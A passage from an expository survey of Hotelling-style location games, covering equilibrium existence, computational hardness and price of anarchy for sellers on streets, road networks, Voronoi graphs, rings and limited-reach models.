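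If sellers may share a spot, the worst case for three improves from 1/6 to 1/7. Suppose two sellers are on the left spot of the same crowded street and one is on the right. The gap between the spots holds at most about $\varepsilon$. Each seller in the pair gets half of what their spot attracts, and each end stretch can hold up to about $3\varepsilon$ before she would move to take that stretch for herself. The whole street therefore holds at most about $7\varepsilon$. Bhaskar and Pyne also show that three sellers can reach 1/7 on every street. They do not know whether an equivalent of the 1/12 bound holds when sellers may share.

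### Finding an equilibrium by computer

Even when an equilibrium exists on an uneven street, it may be hard to find. Bhaskar and Pyne give algorithms for three versions of the problem, all with sellers on distinct sites. The algorithms use an exact test that replaces the faulty conditions. A placement is an equilibrium if and only if every seller is at the best site between her two neighbours and no newcomer, in any gap, could get more than the worst-off seller gets now.

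Suppose sellers must choose from a list of $n$ sites. A seller's share depends only on her neighbours, so the algorithm can work along the street from right to left, three neighbouring sellers at a time. For every possible trio, it records whether the sellers further right can be placed so that the test holds so far. It needs to store only the smallest share among those sellers and the largest share a newcomer could get. The running time grows in proportion to $mn^{12}$, which is polynomial but impractical for a hundred sites, at least without a better implementation.

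If sellers may stand anywhere and users are spread along the street with a smooth density, the algorithm lays a fine grid over the street. Moving each seller to a grid point changes the sellers' shares only a little. If there is a placement in which no seller can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by moving, the algorithm finds one in which no seller can gain more than $4\varepsilon$. Whether any algorithm can find an exact equilibrium in this case was still an open question when the paper was written.

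In the remaining case, users are at whole-number positions and sellers can locate anywhere. Surprisingly, Bhaskar and Pyne found an example with 24 users and five sellers in which the only equilibrium places a seller neither at a user's position nor halfway between two users. They proved that if an equilibrium exists, there is one in which every position is a multiple of $1/2^m$, so irrational positions are never needed. Checking all those positions takes time exponential in the number of sellers, and they do not know whether this can be avoided. On general networks, even deciding whether an equilibrium exists is computationally hard.

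### Users at a few points

With many sellers, an exact equilibrium exists again if the users live at finitely many points. Suppose half of the users live in a town and a quarter in each of two villages. Eight sellers open shops, four in the town and two in each village, so each gets 1/8 of the users. A seller who moves from a village to the town becomes the fifth there and gets 1/10. One who moves to a village from elsewhere becomes the third there and gets 1/12. A shop on the road between them gets nothing, since every user already has a shop where they live. No seller gains by moving, whatever the distances between the places.

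Núñez and Scarsini (2016) showed that a game of this kind has a pure equilibrium once there are enough sellers. Their version has finitely many sites, and users may live anywhere as long as each has a favourite site. *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) covers both versions and gives a sufficient number of sellers. If $p_0$ is the fraction of users at the smallest point, a pure equilibrium exists whenever $n \ge 2/p_0$. Here $p_0$ is 1/4, so eight sellers suffice. Further sellers can be added one at a time, each going where she gets the most, so the ninth goes to the town and gets 1/10. The D'Hondt method allocates parliamentary seats in the same way, with places as parties and sellers as seats.

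The threshold ensures that at least two sellers can stand at every point. A seller who is alone at a point can leave it and still attract some of its users, so she may gain by moving. Suppose ten sellers can open only in three places, with 10, 15 and 75 per cent of the users, and the two small places are close together. If a small place has no seller, someone moves in. If both are occupied and one has two or more sellers, one of those sellers does better by moving to the big place. If each has one seller, the seller in the smallest place does better by joining her neighbour, because they then split the users of both places and get 12.5 per cent each. So there is no equilibrium. With twenty sellers, there is an equilibrium with two, three and fifteen sellers in the three places, where each seller gets 5 per cent of the users. Frongillo and colleagues construct examples without an equilibrium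 for numbers of sellers arbitrarily close to $2/p_0$ from below, so the threshold cannot be lowered in general.

Four sellers can share the town because all its users live at a single spot. A seller who moves slightly aside loses all of them to the three who stay. On a street with a smooth density, she would instead win everyone on that side of the spot. The rule that a single peak allows at most two sellers therefore doesn't apply to the eight sellers, even if the town lies between the two villages and the users seem to have a single peak.

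If the town's users are spread along even a short main street, the equilibrium disappears. One of the four sellers in the middle could move slightly to one side and take half the town, which would double her share to about a quarter. With users spread out this way, their distribution would have three peaks, one for each place, and at most six sellers could be in equilibrium. Treating the town as a single point looks cruder, but it is more realistic unless people would choose a shop because it is ten metres closer.

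Users also benefit. Frongillo and colleagues show that once $n$ exceeds $1/p_0$, every pure equilibrium has a seller at every point, so users at these points don't have to travel. In the two-hamlet example, if we treat each hamlet as a single point, adding a third seller reduces the average walk from 400 metres to zero.

The same mathematics describes a forecasting contest in which the forecast closest to the actual outcome wins the prize. The forecasts are the sites and the possible outcomes are the users. Suppose seven forecasters all believe that the chance of rain is 70 per cent. In equilibrium, five forecast rain with certainty and two forecast a dry day with certainty. A forecaster who reported 70 per cent would never win, because someone else would always be exactly right. The average of the seven forecasts is 71 per cent, close to the 70 per cent that they all believe and none of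 them reports.

### Choosing at random

Shaked's mixed equilibrium for three sellers requires users to be evenly spread. For unevenly spread users, Osborne and Pitchik showed in 1986 that the sellers' random choices approach the distribution of users as the number of sellers grows, provided the density is smooth. If a tenth of users live on some stretch, about a tenth of sellers will end up there. Frongillo and colleagues prove a similar result for users at finitely many points. With enough sellers, the probability of choosing a point differs from its fraction of users by at most $1/n$. For the town and its villages, this holds once there are a couple of hundred sellers, far more than the eight that suffice for a pure equilibrium.

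Competing sellers spread out in proportion to the users, but a planner would spread them more evenly. On a long stretch with user density $f$ and evenly spaced sellers of density $\lambda$, users walk $1/(4\lambda)$ on average. Minimising the total $\int f/(4\lambda)\,dx$ for a given number of sellers makes $\lambda$ proportional to $\sqrt{f}$. If nine users in ten live on one half of the street, the planner puts three times as many sellers there as on the other half, whereas competing sellers put nine times as many. Sellers who choose at random also leave uneven gaps, which doubles the average walk for any given density of sellers. With many sellers, users on this street walk roughly 2.5 times as far as they would under the planner's placement, compared with twice as far if they lived evenly along it.

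## Facilities on networks

On a road network, a shop at a junction can draw users from several directions. Fournier and Scarsini study the fixed-price game on networks whose roads can have any length. Users are spread evenly along the roads and go to the nearest facility, and sellers can open anywhere on the network. Much of the reasoning for a single street still applies, but junctions create long ranges in the number of sellers for which no pure equilibrium exists.

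### A star of six roads

The simplest network with a junction is a star, in which $k \ge 3$ roads of length 1 meet at a centre. Suppose there are six roads, and count each seller's users in units of the number who live along one road.

In every equilibrium, at least one seller is at the centre. If nobody is, the seller closest to it can move a small distance $\varepsilon$ towards it, losing $\varepsilon/2$ on her own road and gaining $\varepsilon/2$ on each of the five others. A street is a star with only two roads, so the gain and the loss cancel, and four sellers can leave the middle empty in equilibrium.

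Two to six sellers are in equilibrium when they all stand at the centre, because each gets at least 1 and a seller who moved out along a road would get slightly less than 1. Three sellers therefore have an equilibrium here, although they have none on a street.

Seven sellers at the centre would get 6/7 each, and one of them could do better by moving onto a road and taking almost all of its customers. In any equilibrium with a seller away from the centre, every road must have two sellers sharing the occupied spot nearest its dead end. A seller alone there would move inwards, as on the street, and if a road had no sellers, one would move onto it. This takes twelve sellers, and at least one more must be at the centre, so there is no equilibrium with seven to twelve sellers.

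With thirteen to sixteen sellers, every road can have a pair, but a member of a pair gains by moving to the centre. Each pair must draw equally from both sides, so it stands two thirds of the way out and each member gets 1/3. The centre draws 1/3 from each road, or 2 in total. If four sellers share the centre, a member of a pair who joins them gets 2/5. If five share it, joining them would give her 2/6, which she already has, so she stays.

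| Sellers on six roads | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|
| 2 to 6 | One, with everybody at the centre |
| 7 to 16 | None |
| 17 and 18 | One, with a pair on each road and the other 5 or 6 at the centre |
| 19 or more | Infinitely many |

With 19 sellers, each road has room for a third seller, who stands alone between the centre and the pair. In one equilibrium, one seller is at the centre, the single sellers are 0.1 from it, and the pairs are 0.7 from it. In another, the single sellers are 0.13 from the centre and the pairs are 0.71 from it.

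For a star with $k$ roads, Fournier and Scarsini prove that there is no equilibrium for $k+1$ to $3k-2$ sellers, exactly one for $3k-1$ or $3k$, and infinitely many for more than $3k$. A star with 50 roads, for example, has no equilibrium for 51 to 148 sellers.

### Enough sellers for any network

Fournier and Scarsini prove that every network has a pure equilibrium once there are enough sellers, and they show how to build one. They measure each seller's share as a length of road and start from a small length $\xi$, which will be the smallest share.

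1. Each junction gets as many sellers as there are roads meeting at it. The next seller along each road stands $2\xi$ away, so each junction seller gets $\xi$.
2. On a road with a dead end, two sellers share a spot at distance $\xi$ from the end.
3. Every road also gets one extra pair, with a gap of $2\xi$ on each side.
4. Single sellers fill the rest of the road at equal distances of between $\xi$ and $2\xi$.

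No gap is longer than $2\xi$, so a seller who moves into one gets at most $\xi$, and every seller already gets at least $\xi$. Sellers who share a spot get exactly $\xi$ each, so a seller who joins them gets less. A single seller serves at most $2\xi$, so a seller who joins her gets at most $\xi$.

The number of sellers in this layout rises as $\xi$ shrinks, but it can skip values. If all the roads are equally long, for example, they all need another seller at the same value of $\xi$. Dömötör Pálvölgyi overlooked these jumps in an unpublished 2011 proof, which Fournier and Scarsini build on. They fix the problem with the extra pair of sellers on each road. If one of the pair leaves, the gaps stay the same and the other gets $2\xi$ instead of $\xi$, so nobody has a new reason to move. Fournier and Scarsini can therefore build the layout for slightly too many sellers and remove at most one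 per road until the number is right.

If the network has $r$ roads of lengths $L_1, \dots, L_r$ and the shortest has length $L_{\min}$, the construction works whenever the number of sellers is at least

$$\sum_{i=1}^{r} \left( 3 + \lceil 5 L_i / L_{\min} \rceil \right).$$

For the star with six roads, the formula gives 48 sellers, although 17 are enough. The gap is especially large when one road is short. If one of the six roads were a tenth as long as the others, the formula would give 273, because the layout has to fit on the shortest road.

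Like the test for the street, the proof relies on users being evenly spread and choosing the nearest facility, so that a seller draws half of a gap wherever she stands in it. In *General distribution of consumers in pure Hotelling games*, Fournier (2016) constructs an almost stable placement for unevenly spread users, provided there are enough sellers and the distribution is sufficiently regular.

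### How far users travel on a network

The bound on the price of anarchy starts from the same argument as on the street, that no stretch of users in an equilibrium is longer than the smallest share. If $\Lambda$ is the total length of the roads and $n$ is the number of sellers, the social cost of an equilibrium is at most $\Lambda^2/2n$.

A planner can do slightly better on a network than on a street, because a facility at a junction of three roads serves three stretches instead of two. To bound this advantage, suppose the planner gets a free facility at every junction. If $a$ roads run between two junctions and $b$ roads run from a junction to a dead end, the users then form at most $M = 2n + 2a + b$ stretches, and their cost is at least $\Lambda^2/2M$. Once there are enough sellers to occupy every junction in equilibrium,

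$$\text{price of anarchy} \le \frac{M}{n} = 2 + \frac{2a+b}{n}.$$

The roads are fixed, so the last term tends to zero as the number of sellers grows, and the limit is at most 2. The price of stability tends to 1 because, in the equilibrium constructed above, the number of shared spots does not depend on the number of sellers, and nearly all the other sellers stand alone with gaps close to $2\xi$, which is almost the spacing a planner would use.

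With a moderate number of sellers, the price of anarchy can exceed 2. Consider a star with three roads of length 1 and 21 sellers. In one equilibrium, three sellers stand at the centre and three pairs stand on each road, so that every seller serves one stretch of length 1/7. The social cost is 3/14, or about 0.214. A planner can reduce it to $1/15 + 1/26$, or about 0.105, by putting one facility at the centre, seven on each of two roads and six on the third. The price of anarchy is therefore at least about 2.04. The ratio slightly exceeds 2 because the planner's layout divides the network into 43 stretches and the equilibrium divides it into 21. With 19 sellers the price of anarchy is 13/7, or about 1.86, and Fournier and Scarsini show that it keeps moving above and below 2 as more sellers join.

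The best equilibrium can have an equally high social cost. On the star with six roads, 18 sellers have a single equilibrium, with 18 stretches of length 1/3 and a social cost of 1. A planner who puts one facility at the centre, three on each of five roads and two on the last lowers the social cost to $5/14 + 1/10$, or about 0.457. Both the price of anarchy and the price of stability are therefore at least $35/16$, or about 2.19. The good equilibria in the limit result require many more than 18 sellers.

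### Sellers at the vertices of a graph

Computer scientists usually study a version in which users and sellers can only be at certain points. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by links. One user lives at each vertex, each seller picks a vertex, and distance is the number of links on the shortest path. This is called the Voronoi game on a graph, after the Voronoi diagram, which divides a space according to which of several given points is closest. Dürr and Nguyen Kim studied when the game has a pure equilibrium, and how hard it is to determine whether one exists, in *Nash equilibria in Voronoi games on graphs* (2007).

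A seller in this game always has a best position, unlike on the street, because there are only finitely many positions to compare. Equilibria can still fail to exist, even with two sellers.

Gerbner, Mészáros and colleagues (2013), in *Advantage in the discrete Voronoi game*, describe a nine-vertex graph on which the second of two sellers to choose can always get at least five users. Six vertices, numbered 1 to 6, form a ring. Vertices 1, 3 and 5 are each also joined to their own extra vertex, which has no other neighbours.

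| One seller stands at | Her rival replies at | The rival serves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3, 4, 5 and the vertices hanging from 3 and 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3, 4, 5 and the vertices hanging from 3 and 5 |
| The vertex hanging from 1 | 1 | Everyone except that vertex |

All other positions are equivalent to one of these by symmetry. Two sellers share nine users, so one of them always has at most 4.5 and can move to get at least 5, which means no pair of positions is an equilibrium.

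The graph has three places with two users each, and wherever one seller stands, her rival can get closer to two of them. Gerbner and colleagues extend this idea to any number $d$ of large towns. They give each site $d$ nonnegative integer coordinates that sum to $d^2$, and they link the sites so that the distance to town $i$ is $d^2$ minus the $i$-th coordinate. The first seller's largest coordinate is at least $d$. Her rival picks the site where that coordinate is $d-1$ lower and every other coordinate is 1 higher, which puts him one step closer to every town except one. With ten towns, he gets about nine tenths of the users.

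### Why there is no quick test

A computer can quickly check whether a given placement is stable. Dürr and Nguyen Kim point out that, with a fixed number of sellers, trying every placement takes polynomial time. On 100 vertices, three sellers have a million possible placements, but twenty have $10^{40}$. Dürr and Nguyen Kim proved that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete when the number of sellers is part of the input. A fast method for this problem would also solve a large family of problems for which no fast method is known.

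The proof encodes 3-Partition, the problem of deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into groups of three with equal sums. Suppose there are nine towns, three with 9,000 people, three with 10,000 and three with 11,000. For every possible group of three towns, there is one site right next to all three. A separate island has the nine-vertex graph from above, with 5,900 people at each vertex who can shop only on the island. Four sellers may open at any of the sites or anywhere on the island.

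If three sellers each take one town of each size, they serve 30,000 people each, and the fourth seller is alone on the island. A second seller on the island could get at most five vertices, or 29,500 people, so none of the three gains by moving there. No other move would let a seller serve more people either, so the placement is an equilibrium.

If the populations are instead 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 11, 11, 11 and 12 thousand, the total is still 90,000, but the towns cannot be divided into three groups of 30,000. The town of 12,000 would have to be grouped with two towns of 9,000, and the remaining six towns do not split evenly. If three sellers divide the towns among them, at least one serves 29,000 people or fewer, so she gains by moving to the island, where the two sellers then keep moving in response to each other without end. No other arrangement of the sellers is stable either, so an equilibrium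 exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Dürr and Nguyen Kim choose the island's population in the same way for any list of numbers.

Bhaskar and Pyne's algorithm for the street avoids this difficulty because a seller on a street competes only with her neighbours, whereas a site in a graph can compete with dozens of others at once.

### Good and bad equilibria on the same graph

Dürr and Nguyen Kim compare the worst equilibrium on a graph with the best one. They argue that the planner's optimum can be an unfair benchmark, since selfish players may be unable to reach it. On some graphs with $n$ vertices and $k$ sellers, the worst equilibrium costs users more than the best by a factor that grows like $\sqrt{n/k}$. On any connected graph, the factor is at most of order $\sqrt{kn}$.

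The graphs with a large gap consist of $k$ pieces, each with a cluster of $b$ users and paths of length about $a$. In the good equilibrium, users in the clusters have a seller close by, and the total cost is of order $kb + ka^2$. In the bad equilibrium, these users are about $a$ steps from a seller, and the total cost is of order $kab + ka^2$. Setting $b = a^2$ makes the total cost about $a$ times as high in the bad equilibrium as in the good one, with $a$ of order $\sqrt{n/k}$.

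The upper bound holds because no seller in an equilibrium can have more than twice as many users as another. Otherwise, the seller with fewer users could move to the other's vertex and get at least half of her users. Every seller therefore serves more than $n/2k$ users, and two neighbouring sellers together serve more than $n/k$. If another equilibrium had no seller near the area these two serve, its worst-off seller, who has at most $n/k$ users, could gain by moving to the middle of that area. So every area that has sellers in one equilibrium must have one fairly close by in any other, which limits how much the costs can differ.

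For a fixed number of sellers, both bounds grow like $\sqrt{n}$. When the number of sellers also grows, the later version of the paper still leaves a gap between the bounds. The price of anarchy is at least this ratio, so it is unbounded on graphs. This doesn't contradict the limit of 2 on road networks, which applies when there are many sellers relative to the number of roads. The graphs here have few sellers and many links.

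### Rings

Marios Mavronicolas and colleagues proved in *Voronoi games on cycle graphs* (2008) that on a ring of vertices, the price of anarchy is 9/4 and the price of stability is 1. A ring of six vertices with two sellers reaches 9/4. Each seller gets three users wherever the two stand, so every placement is an equilibrium. If both sellers are at the same vertex, the users travel distances of 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, for a total of 9. If the sellers are opposite each other, two users travel 0 and four travel 1, for a total of 4. On a continuous loop, the price of anarchy is at most 2.

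A continuous loop also has an equilibrium for every number of sellers, but a ring of $n$ vertices has one only if the number of sellers is at most $2n/3$ or at least $n$. A ring of six vertices has none for five sellers, and a ring of 100 has none for 67 to 99. When the sellers nearly fill the ring, the number of users a seller gets depends on how she splits the few remaining users with others, and some seller can always move to get a better split.

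Even where an equilibrium exists, sellers may not find it. Dürr and Nguyen Kim give an example on a ring in which sellers who always make their best move never settle. If sellers who share a vertex get nothing, however, the moves always come to an end. Each seller then serves half the distance between her two neighbours, so she gains by moving into another gap only if it is longer than her two old gaps combined. Her old gaps merge when she leaves, and her arrival splits the new gap into two shorter ones. If the gaps are listed from longest to shortest and the lists are ordered as a dictionary orders words, every profitable move produces an earlier list, so no placement can recur. The list serves as a potential function, although it is not a single number.

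### Two sellers

With two sellers, each has exactly half of the users in equilibrium, because a seller with less could move to her rival's vertex and get half. Gur, Saban and Stier-Moses (2011), in *The Competitive Facility Location Problem in a Duopoly*, call a vertex a winning strategy if a seller there gets at least half of the users wherever her rival goes. An equilibrium exists exactly when there is such a vertex, and in any equilibrium both sellers are at winning vertices.

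A tree, which is a connected graph without cycles, always has a winning vertex, where a seller cannot lose to a rival. Eiselt and Laporte showed in 1991 that the winning vertices of a tree are its medians, the vertices with the smallest total distance to all users. No branch leading away from a median holds more than half of the users, and a rival to a seller located there can win at most one branch. Two sellers on a street both locate in the middle for the same reason.

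A vertex on a ring can be a winning vertex only if no half of the ring that excludes it holds more than half of the users. In an example from Gur and colleagues, the populations round a ring of six vertices are 1, 100, 1, 100, 1 and 100. Whichever vertex a seller picks, her rival can get 201 of the 303 users. If one of the 100-user vertices has 200 users instead, it becomes a winning vertex, because a rival can then get at most 201 of the 403 users.

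Gur and colleagues reduce more complicated graphs to these cases. They cut the graph into blocks at every vertex whose removal would disconnect it, and arrange the blocks as a tree. The winning vertices can only be in the block at the centre of this tree, or at one of the cutting vertices there. The researchers count each person outside this block as living at the vertex through which that person enters it. If the central block is a ring or a single vertex, checking for an equilibrium takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

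They also prove that a winning vertex on any graph has a total distance to users no larger than that of its neighbours. Moving one link from vertex $y$ to vertex $v$ changes each user's distance by at most 1, so the total rises by the number of users closer to $y$ and falls by the number closer to $v$. If $y$ is a winning vertex, at least as many users are closer to $y$ as to $v$, so the total cannot fall. On rectangular grids, which resemble the street plans of many cities, a vertex whose total is no larger than its neighbours' also has the smallest total overall, so two sellers in equilibrium must stand at medians. Whether this holds for every graph was an open question in the paper.

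Both sellers can stand at the same median, and users then travel as far as if there were only one well-placed shop, which can be much farther than the optimum. Suppose a path of 20 links joins two villages, each with a central vertex and 100 neighbouring vertices. In the only equilibrium, both sellers are halfway along the path, and users travel 2,310 links in total. With one shop in each village centre, they would travel 300. As with the two hamlets on a street, the price of anarchy has no upper limit. Gur and colleagues show that removing links never helps on graphs whose central block is a ring or a single vertex, so the worst cases among these graphs are trees. In road traffic, by contrast, closing a road sometimes shortens everyone's journey.

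*Two Influence Maximization Games on Graphs Made Temporal* (2021) and *Nash Equilibria in Reverse Temporal Voronoi Games* (2024) let links appear or vanish over time. If every vertex has a permanent link to every other, two sellers always get half each and any placement is an equilibrium. The 2024 paper shows that this can fail when the links are added one after another. It also gives a growing grid on which two sellers have no equilibrium.

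### Taking turns

Gerbner and colleagues also study two players who take turns placing several facilities each. If the first player can secure a fraction $f$ of the users when each player places one facility, she can secure between $f/2$ and $(1+f)/2$ when each places any larger number. On a tree, $f$ is at least one half, so she can always secure at least a quarter of the users. If each player places two facilities, she can secure more than a third on every tree, but only slightly more on some.

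This game is also hard to solve. Teramoto, Demaine and Uehara (2011) proved in *Voronoi game on graphs* that deciding whether the second player can win is PSPACE-complete in general. Computer scientists believe PSPACE-complete problems are even harder than NP-complete ones.

### Sellers with a short list of sites

In practice, a firm may hold options on only a few sites, and its rivals on others. *Voronoi Choice Games* (Boppana, Hod and colleagues, 2016) gives each seller her own list of $m$ possible sites. The dictionary argument proves that a pure equilibrium always exists on a loop where no two options coincide. It works even when sellers can't move anywhere they like, because it requires only that every profitable move breaks up a longer gap than the ones it joins.

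The result depends on users going to the nearest facility in either direction. If the loop is instead a one-way ring road and motorists stop at the first petrol station they reach, a station's share is a single gap and the argument no longer holds. Boppana and colleagues proved that if sellers have four or more options, deciding whether an equilibrium exists in this one-way case is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

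If each station's $m$ options are random points on the ring road, the average number of pure equilibria is between $0.19^{m-1}m$ and $m$ for any number of stations. With two options each, that means between 0.38 and 2. The upper bound holds because $n$ stations have $m^n$ possible selections, each of which is stable with probability at most $1/m^{n-1}$. Because the average is so low, a typical ring road has few pure equilibria, but the bounds do not determine how often there are none.

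### In the plane

When users are spread evenly over a plane, a planner's best layout gives each facility a hexagonal area, as August Lösch argued in 1940 and Bollobás and Stern confirmed in 1972. The known results for competing sellers are mostly negative. For example, if the users live in three equal towns at the corners of a triangle, two sellers have no equilibrium, because wherever one locates, the other can get closer to two of the towns.

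When each seller chooses from a short list of sites, Boppana and colleagues found that for any number of sellers from three upwards there are examples with no equilibrium, so adding sellers does not guarantee one as it does on a road network. In their smallest example, the third seller's choice does not matter. Each of the other two chooses between a northern and a southern site, and all four sites are very close together. If both choose north or both choose south, the border between them runs north to south and the first seller gets the larger part. If they choose differently, the border runs roughly east to west and each gets about half. The first seller therefore wants to match the second, and the second wants to avoid a match, so one of them always wants to switch. The sites in this example were carefully arranged. After simulations with random sites, Boppana and colleagues conjectured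 that an equilibrium almost always exists when there are many sellers.

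## Users who will only travel so far

On the streets and networks described so far, every user goes to a seller, however far away the nearest one is. If sellers instead have a limited reach, a user with no seller in reach stays at home. The attraction rule must also specify whether a user with several sellers in reach picks one at random or goes to the nearest. When the reach is short, both rules can lead to the same equilibrium with the same shares. But of the two rules, only random choice guarantees that a pure equilibrium exists.

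### Splitting evenly among the sellers in reach

Feldman, Fiat and Obraztsova (2016), in *Variations on the Hotelling-Downs Model*, had in mind a sunbather who sees little difference between two ice-cream vendors when both are close enough. In their model, users are spread evenly along the street, all sellers have the same reach, and a user who can reach several sellers divides her custom equally among them. *Hotelling-Downs Model with Limited Attraction* extends this to any user density $f$ and lets each seller have her own reach. If $c(x)$ is the number of sellers that a user at $x$ can reach, a seller at $x_i$ with reach $r_i$ has the share

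$$s_i = \int_{x_i - r_i}^{x_i + r_i} \frac{f(x)}{c(x)}\,dx.$$

Distance determines only whether a seller is within a user's reach, so being closer gives a seller no further advantage. A seller who moves right next to a rival splits nearly the same users with the rival as she would at the rival's own spot, instead of taking everyone on her side as in the classic street model. Shares therefore change smoothly as sellers move, without the jumps that leave a seller in that model with no best position.

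The game also has a potential function:

$$\Phi = \int_0^1 f(x)\left(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac{1}{c(x)}\right)dx.$$

A user with no seller in reach contributes nothing, a user with one contributes 1, a user with two contributes 1.5, and so on. The 1.5 in the earlier two-beach example was this sum for two sellers.

Suppose a seller moves out of reach of a user who had $c$ sellers in reach. The user's sum loses its last term, $1/c$, which is what the seller was getting from that user. If the move brings the seller within reach of a new user who already had $c$ other sellers, that user's sum gains $1/(c+1)$, which is what the seller now gets. Added over all users, the change in $\Phi$ equals the change in the mover's share, so a placement that maximises $\Phi$ is a pure equilibrium. Such a placement exists because $\Phi$ varies continuously and the street includes its end points.

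This proof needs only a list of the users a seller would reach from each site, so it works in the plane and on networks as well as on a street. In the plane, two sellers facing three equal towns at the corners of a triangle had no equilibrium under the nearest-facility rule. Suppose instead that each seller's reach is slightly more than half the distance between two towns, so that she can serve two towns but not three. If one seller serves towns A and B and the other serves B and C, each has one town to herself and half of another. Neither can gain by moving, so this is an equilibrium.

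### How many users the sellers serve

The sellers' shares add up to participation, the number of users served. Participation at the best possible placement is at most twice what it is in any equilibrium. The proof matches each seller with one of the sites that a planner would use. If she moved there, she would get at least all the users within reach of that site whom nobody serves in equilibrium. Since she doesn't move, her present share is at least that large. Adding these bounds over all sellers shows that the users whom only the planner would serve are no more numerous than those served in equilibrium.

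If all $n$ sellers have the same reach, the bound falls to $2 - 1/n$, because a seller who moved to one of the planner's sites would also get at least a $1/n$ share of each user there who already had a seller. *Hotelling-Downs Model with Limited Attraction* gives an example that reaches this bound. The street is divided into $n$ equal stretches, each as long as one seller can serve, and one stretch has $n$ times as many users as each of the others. If all the sellers stand in the middle of the busy stretch, each gets as many users as she would get alone in any other stretch, so none has a reason to move. Together they serve only $n/(2n-1)$ of the users, although they could serve everyone by taking one stretch each.

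With two sellers, the outcome can depend on a choice that makes no difference to the seller making it. In one example, half of the street holds two thirds of the users, the other half holds one third, and each seller can reach users up to a quarter of the street away. If one seller stands in the middle of the busy half, the other gets one third of the users wherever she stands, as long as her whole reach lies within the street. If she joins her rival, a third of the users go unserved. If she serves the quiet half instead, everyone is served and her rival's share doubles to two thirds. No equilibrium between two sellers with equal reach can be more unequal than this, because a seller can always move to her rival's spot and get at least half of what the rival had.

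When users are spread evenly, the losses are much smaller. Feldman and colleagues found that two sellers always serve as many users as possible. With three, the price of anarchy is at most 1.2, and it is exactly 1.2 when the reach is 1/6. Sellers at 1/6, 1/3 and 2/3 then leave the last sixth of the street unserved. Neither of the first two would gain by moving there, because each would still get a quarter of all users.

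With more than three sellers, everyone is served in equilibrium once the number of sellers times their reach exceeds the length of the street. The stretches the sellers can serve cover the street more than twice over, so some user can reach three sellers. The middle one of those three shares all her users with at least one of the others, so she gets at most half of the users in her reach. If some users had no seller, she would gain by moving to the edge of that gap, where she would have some users to herself and share the rest with only one neighbour. Ten sellers on a one-kilometre street therefore serve everyone if users will walk slightly more than 100 metres, while a planner could place the sellers to serve everyone with a reach of 50 metres.

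### Paying only the largest seller

Both papers also study a winner-takes-all contest, in which only the seller with the largest share earns anything and tied winners split the prize. The potential function does not work here, because a seller's payoff is no longer a sum over her users. She may even gain by losing users. In an example from *Hotelling-Downs Model with Limited Attraction*, one seller serves half of the users and another serves a third. If the weaker seller moves to the leader's location, each serves a quarter of the users, and the weaker seller gets half of the prize instead of nothing.

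The paper also proves that no function can track the payoffs in the way $\Phi$ tracks shares. Suppose the left and right thirds of a street each hold 4/9 of the users and the middle third holds 1/9. Three sellers with reach 1/6 stand together in the middle of the left third. If one seller moves to the middle of the right third, she wins alone, so the function would have to rise. But the sellers can also reach the same placement in four moves. The first seller moves to the point 5/9 and loses her part of the prize, and a second seller follows her there and loses hers. Then the first seller moves to the middle of the right third and the second returns to her starting point. Neither of these last two moves changes the mover's payoff, which stays at zero. Along this route the function would have to fall twice and then stay level. The proof does not rule out a looser kind of potential, one that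 rises with every profitable move but may change in any direction when the mover's payoff stays the same.

Pure equilibria still exist in every case settled so far. Feldman and colleagues proved this for evenly spread users. *Hotelling-Downs Model with Limited Attraction* proves it for any density of users when sellers have equal reach and either there are at most three sellers or their reach is at least a quarter of the street.

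These equilibria can leave many more users without a seller. When users are evenly spread, two sellers tie wherever they stand, as long as each one's reach lies within the street, so both may stand at the same spot. The price of anarchy is then 2 for any reach up to 1/4. Adding sellers does not always help. Suppose the reach is 0.1, one seller stands at 0.2, another at 0.8, and any number of others at 0.5. The gaps between the stretches they serve are 0.1 wide, so a seller who left 0.5 would have at most 0.1 of the users to herself and would share the rest of her stretch, for a total of 0.15. At least one of the two leaders would still have 0.2. No seller therefore has a reason to move, and 40 per cent of the users have no seller.

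Feldman and colleagues apply the comparison to a television talent show, in which singers choose a style of music. A single prize costs the broadcaster less, but paying singers in proportion to their votes covers more styles if there are enough singers. They suggest that state funding of political parties in proportion to their support might also raise turnout, but call this conclusion "a bit of a stretch".

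### Topics in place of locations

The potential function depends only on which users each choice attracts, so the choices need not be places. In *Equilibrium Analysis of Customer Attraction Games* (Deng, Gan and colleagues, 2023), video producers choose topics. Each topic interests some set of users, and a user interested in several producers' topics splits her attention among those producers. The market-sharing games of Michel Goemans and colleagues and the covering games of Martin Gairing have the same structure. Gairing asked how to divide users' value so that every equilibrium serves nearly as many users as possible, a question that belongs with sharing rules set by a platform.

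The price of anarchy is again 2, and the worst case has the same structure as the one on the street. One popular topic interests as many users as there are producers, and every other topic interests a single user. All the producers choose the popular topic, where each gets one user.

Deng and colleagues show that finding a pure equilibrium can be hard even though one always exists. In their construction, two producers each choose which of two users to attract, and each user has one unit of attention. The potential is 2 if the producers choose different users and 1.5 if they choose the same one. Many such pairs, combined and weighted, can represent any network in which each point must go on one of two sides, preferably opposite its most important neighbours. Finding a stable division of such a network is a standard PLS-complete problem, and nobody knows a fast method for solving it. But an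 approximate equilibrium is easy to find. If the producer with the most to gain always moves next, the game gets within any chosen percentage of an equilibrium in a reasonable number of moves.

The guarantee also depends on producers being equally attractive. Deng and colleagues let users choose among producers in proportion to each producer's weight, which might represent fame. An equilibrium still exists with two producers but may not with three. Their example has four groups of users, P and S with two users each and Q and R with one each. A famous producer has weight 4, and a newcomer and a third producer each have weight 1. The third producer always attracts P and S.

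| Famous producer attracts | Newcomer attracts | Famous producer's users | Newcomer's users |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | P and R | 2.33 | 1.33 |
| P and Q | Q and S | 2.40 | 1.20 |
| R and S | Q and S | 2.33 | 1.33 |
| R and S | P and R | 2.40 | 1.20 |

The newcomer does better when it and the famous producer meet in a large group, where the third producer also takes a share, and the famous producer does better when they meet in a small one. In every row of the table, one of the two wants to switch, and the switches form a cycle.

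### Going to the nearest seller in reach

In another version of the game, a user with several sellers in reach goes to the closest. Fournier, Van der Straeten and Weibull (2020) solved this version for two sellers in *Spatial competition with unit-demand functions*. They assume that the density of users is symmetric and falls away from a single peak, and that its logarithm is concave, which excludes very long tails. The normal distribution meets these conditions.

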